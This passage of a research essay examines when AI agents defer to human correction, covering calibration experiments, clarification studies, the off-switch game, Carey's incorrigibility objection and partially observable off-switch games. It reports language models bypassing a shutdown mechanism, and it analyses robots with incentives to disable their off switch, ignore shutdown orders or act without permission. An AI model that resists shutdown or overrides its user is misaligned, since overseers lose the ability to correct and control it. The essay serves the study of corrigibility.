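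| | Unfamiliar fact, grey badge | Unfamiliar fact, green badge | Studied fact, grey badge | Studied fact, green badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser is right | 65% | 95% | 32% | 83% |
| Weighs both parties' knowledge | switch | switch | **keep** | switch |
| Responds to wording and tone | same rate | same rate | same rate | same rate |
| Same push from every adviser | higher rate | higher rate | lower rate | lower rate |
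| Follows the badge's record only | lower rate | higher rate | lower rate | higher rate |

The third column matters most. A model that weighs both parties' knowledge should switch much less there than in any other column. If every adviser has the same effect on the model, the third and fourth columns should match. If the model follows only the badge's record, the first and third should match. If the model is responding to wording and tone, all the columns should match.

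None of the studies above combines these conditions. If a model showed the predicted pattern, its behaviour might still come from a habit, but that habit would have to use both the model's own knowledge and the record of an unfamiliar adviser. The experimenter could then vary the green badge's record to test whether the model weighs the two correctly. For the studied facts, the model should begin to switch when that record passes 80%.

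## From uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about what people want

The bridge in that experiment opened in either 1911 or 1934, regardless of what anyone wants. Most tests of deference use factual questions like this because researchers can check against an answer key whether a model was right to defer. But in the off-switch game, the robot may know every fact about its proposed action and still not know whether the human wants it. Wängberg and colleagues point out that a robot may process data faster than a person, but the person knows by definition what the action is worth to her.

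A user who disputes a date may be guessing, but she is a much more accurate adviser about what she wants. When she says she doesn't want something, she is usually right, though she may misjudge the consequences or press the wrong key. If a model treated "Does she want this?" as an uncertain question and the user as a very accurate adviser, the same rule for deferring would apply. But a factual test can't show that a model treats the user's wishes as uncertain.

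### Calibrated about facts, certain about the goal

Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space on her laptop, and it finds a large folder of videos that she hasn't opened for three years. The assistant estimates how much space deleting them would free, whether any program needs them and whether a backup exists. When it is 90% confident about facts like these, it is right 90% of the time. But it assumes she wants as much free space as possible, and it assigns zero probability to her wanting to keep the videos. She notices what it is doing and types "stop".

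Suppose people who want to keep a folder type "stop" 90% of the time, and people who don't want it type "stop" by mistake 3% of the time. The order is then 30 times as likely if she wants the videos as if she doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 30, so an assistant that had thought there was a 10% chance she wanted them would raise it to 77%. One that started at 0.1% would reach only 3%, and one that started at zero would stay at zero.

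The assistant with no doubt about what she wanted would conclude that she had told it to stop by mistake. It might stop anyway if its training had taught it to obey such orders, but not out of uncertainty. It would still look perfectly calibrated on a test of factual questions.

### What the argument needs

Getting from the factual experiments to deference over goals takes three premises:

1. The model represents uncertainty about what the person wants.
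2. It treats the person's intervention as evidence about what they want.
3. It lets that evidence govern what it does.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives similar conditions for the off-switch result. The agent's uncertainty about its objective must be calibrated, and it must regard human interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective. The paper also repeats a warning from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

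This all assumes that the agent's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes tests in which several language models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which is a reason to doubt that models have this aim.

The experiments on factual questions support a counterpart of each premise. Hidden states carry information about whether an answer is right, Gemma 3 12B abandoned its answer more often when its adviser was more accurate, and steering Gemma 3 27B changed how often it abstained. But in all of these the uncertainty was about a fact. Experiments with ambiguous requests come closer to testing uncertainty about what people want, because the model has to work out what the user has in mind.

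### When the request is ambiguous

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle task in which a human helper sees a target pattern and tells an AI worker which pieces to place. The worker sees 24 similar pieces but not the target. If the helper asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the worker can ask which one or choose one without asking.

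The researchers asked the models to assign a probability to each candidate piece. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, vaguer instructions raised the entropy of these probabilities from 1.9 to 4.0 bits, roughly from an even split over four pieces to an even split over sixteen. The error rate rose from 0% to 77%. So the models represent some uncertainty about what a person means and can report it.

However, adding pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated beliefs. Those beliefs reflected how vague an instruction was, but not whether two pieces fitted it. This would be expected if the models' uncertainty came mainly from the wording, as the imitation hypothesis suggests.

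The models also seldom asked for clarification when they were uncertain. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. On most of the turns where their beliefs were most spread out, the models still placed a piece without asking, and the accuracy of these placements was low.

Telling models to ask doesn't seem to be enough. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, instructed three vision-language models to request clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant. The models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable request. In ordinary question answering, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions but almost never asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, and the highest rate on ambiguous questions without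 context was about 5%.

A model can know which piece someone means and still know little about what they value. According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), most research on clarifying questions concerns requests for information. The paper instead uses clarification to learn the preferences behind a loosely defined quality. If someone wants a "cosy" restaurant, for example, facts about restaurants can't settle what "cosy" means to them.

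Some of the decisions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study of handing over decisions depended on one person's taste. They gave models five of a user's film ratings and the average ratings of two other films, then asked them to predict which of the two the user would rate higher. This task resembles the off-switch game more closely than the puzzle does, because the right answer is the person's own preference.

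But when the prompt included an accuracy figure, the models could rely on it, and when it didn't, their confidence could only be inferred from how often they handed over the decision. The link between a model's doubt about someone's taste and its decision to hand over therefore remains untested even here. The models' inferred confidence, averaged across all kinds of decision, ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The model appeared overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

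### When a question is worth asking

A low rate of asking can be reasonable. An assistant booking a flight may not know whether its user prefers the window or the aisle, but if only middle seats are left, the answer can't change the booking. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the best question is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that matters for the decision, which may not be where the agent is most unsure. Measuring whether asking rises with entropy can therefore penalise a sensible agent. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, also records how much performance improves per question asked. This reasoning doesn't justify the models' low rate of asking in the puzzle, though, because choosing the wrong piece there is an error.

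Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used a method that weighs the expected gain from asking a question against the burden on the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when the burden was high. *CLAIM* (2026) uses the entropy of several models' answers to decide which requests to clarify, then trains on the results. Designers can evidently use uncertainty about a request to guide when a system asks questions, but neither system shows that a model would weigh the gain from asking against the burden unprompted.

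An assistant that asks a clarifying question keeps control of what happens next, whereas the robot in the off-switch game has to give up the decision to the human. A model might therefore ask about details but still resist being overruled.

### Obeying an order or learning from it

The premise that a model treats an intervention as evidence has the least support. In the moral-verdict experiment, a user's opinion changed what models said about a scenario, but that opinion was about somebody's conduct, not about what the user wanted the model to do. When a model halts because a user says "stop", it may have learned something about the user, or it may only be following an instruction.

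The assistant's next action could show whether it has learned from the order or merely obeyed it. If the user stops the laptop assistant from deleting one folder of family videos, an assistant that has learned should leave her other family videos alone and carry on clearing the browser cache. One that merely obeys might move on to the next folder of videos. The researcher could also vary the evidence by telling the assistant that the user's cat had walked across the keyboard. The assistant should then change its view of her wishes much less, though it might still check with her.

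A single order can be ambiguous too. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds. When the human responds to a proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it has a reason to stay on because it could still find a better one in the remaining 99 rounds. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removes the problem because she can reject a proposal without ending the game.

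### Why uncertainty is necessary

Even an agent that interprets interventions correctly has no reason to defer to a fallible person unless it is uncertain about what that person wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* for a game where the human first sends the robot a set of her past choices. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and considers a new recipe. It can make the new recipe, keep to her usual one or let her decide. She is *boundedly rational*, meaning that she sometimes picks the recipe she would like less, especially when she would like the two almost equally.

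Let $m$ be the robot's estimate of how much better the new recipe is for her, $s^2$ the variance of that estimate and $v$ the variance of the noise in her choice. Writing $\tau = \sqrt{s^2 + v}$, the expected payoffs in the paper simplify to the following advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative:

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{\tau}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\tau}\right).$$

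Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The first term is the gain from the human's knowledge and the second is the loss from overrides unrelated to that knowledge, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula for a fallible human.

If the robot is certain, $s^2$ is zero and the gain disappears, but the loss remains. With $m = 1$ and $v = 1$, for example, deferring is then worse by 0.16. It is still worse by 0.02 at $s^2 = 1$, but better by 0.22 at $s^2 = 3$. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the robot to do better by deferring to a boundedly rational human. If the human never errs, an uncertain robot always does best to defer, while a certain one does equally well either way. But if communicating reduces the payoff even slightly, the certain robot never defers.

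Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Three other robots that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer, and they differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't rely on models that ignore uncertainty.

The result applies to an agent that defers only when this serves the human's preferences. A language model may instead defer because its training rewarded obedience, so we can't infer from its deference that it is uncertain. The result also leaves open whether a model that gives probabilities for its next word is at all uncertain about what its user wants.

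Ordinary preference training may make this worse. Annotators usually have to choose between two replies, even when they find them impossible to compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that someone forced to make such a choice may later reverse it, and so look less rational than she is. An agent that treated those reversals as errors would have less reason to defer to her.

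### Carey's objection

An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong things. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on a preference only she knows, and the robot correctly gives each case a probability of one half. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the disastrous outcome at +54.

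With the error, the robot prefers the risky action whichever preference the human has, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. It still learns about her preference from her order to shut down, but nothing it could learn would make it stop. The disaster happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot.

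If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey, she can order it to take the safe action and then shut down, for an expected payoff of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can press the button.

Carey's worked games use errors in the reward function, but he says that, with trivial changes to the games, a mistaken prior would cause the same problem. The laptop assistant, for example, may be unsure about many of its user's preferences, but it has ruled out the one that explains her order. The discussion of Freedman and Gleave's work gives a similar case, in which an assistant is so convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream that it dismisses her plea for chocolate as a cognitive bias.

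Any method can fail if its designers implement it wrongly, as that discussion also notes. But Carey replies that an off switch exists for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers getting the agent's beliefs right. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) report that no known algorithm gave systems an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples. Freedman and Gleave are more hopeful about some failures. When their agents stopped meeting the strict standard for accepting correction, they typically paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. But those agents didn't have the sign error that makes Carey's robot dangerous.

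Carey's faulty robot is as unsure as possible about the human's preference, and it ignores her anyway. So high average uncertainty about users' wishes in an experiment would not be reassuring. A test would have to include preferences the model is likely to have overlooked and check whether an objection can still change its plan.

### When an agent should not wait

Low deference doesn't necessarily count against the theory, because a well-meaning agent may know something the person doesn't. Suppose an assistant can restart its user's computer to install a security update. Only she knows whether she is busy, and only the assistant knows whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes. The table shows how much restarting is worth to her in each of four equally likely cases. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0.

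| | No attack | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| User free | +2 | +6 |
| User busy | −6 | +4 |

If the assistant always waits for her permission and can't explain why it is asking, she will allow the restart when she is free and refuse when she is busy, because a restart when she is busy is worth −1 on average. The expected payoff is $(2+6)/4 = 2$. If the assistant instead restarts at once during an attack and waits otherwise, the expected payoff rises to $(2+6+4)/4 = 3$. She is better off even though the assistant defers only half the time, because a restart during an attack is worthwhile whether or not she is busy.

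Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study such cases in general in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best policy can involve acting without permission even when this sometimes does harm. In one of their games, an assistant that deletes files gets an average payoff of 1 if it always waits and 1.75 if it runs one type of code immediately, although that code fails on half of the computers.

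Giving the human more information can even reduce deference. In a variant of the file game, the human at first knows only roughly which operating system she has, and the assistant does best to ask permission before running either type of code. Once she knows the exact version, it should ask about only one type and run the other immediately, which raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3. She can then infer from a request which type of code is waiting, and she knows enough about her system to use that information well.

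These policies are best only when judged by the payoffs written into the game. Garber and colleagues warn that these payoffs may leave out part of what a person cares about, and an assistant that acts alone to maximise them could then do real harm. They also assume a rational human, free feedback and a single round, and they leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

An assistant that can explain itself has less reason to act alone. If it could tell the user about the attack, she would allow the restart even when busy, so waiting would also be worth 3. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss, although a more limited channel can make it defer less. Language models can usually describe what they know, so a fair test would let the model do so before it decides whether to wait.

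The description also has to help the person judge. In the second part of the puzzle study, 210 people judged recorded moves from the helper's position, and only one of the five groups could see the worker's board. People who had only the worker's usual messages accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt on exactly the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of them. But when the model's own entropy determined where the doubt appeared, expressing doubt could do more harm than good, because that entropy barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. Poelitz and colleagues tested how people judged recordings, not how they corrected a model live, but their result shows how a model could defer to someone who knows what she wants and still get the wrong decision.
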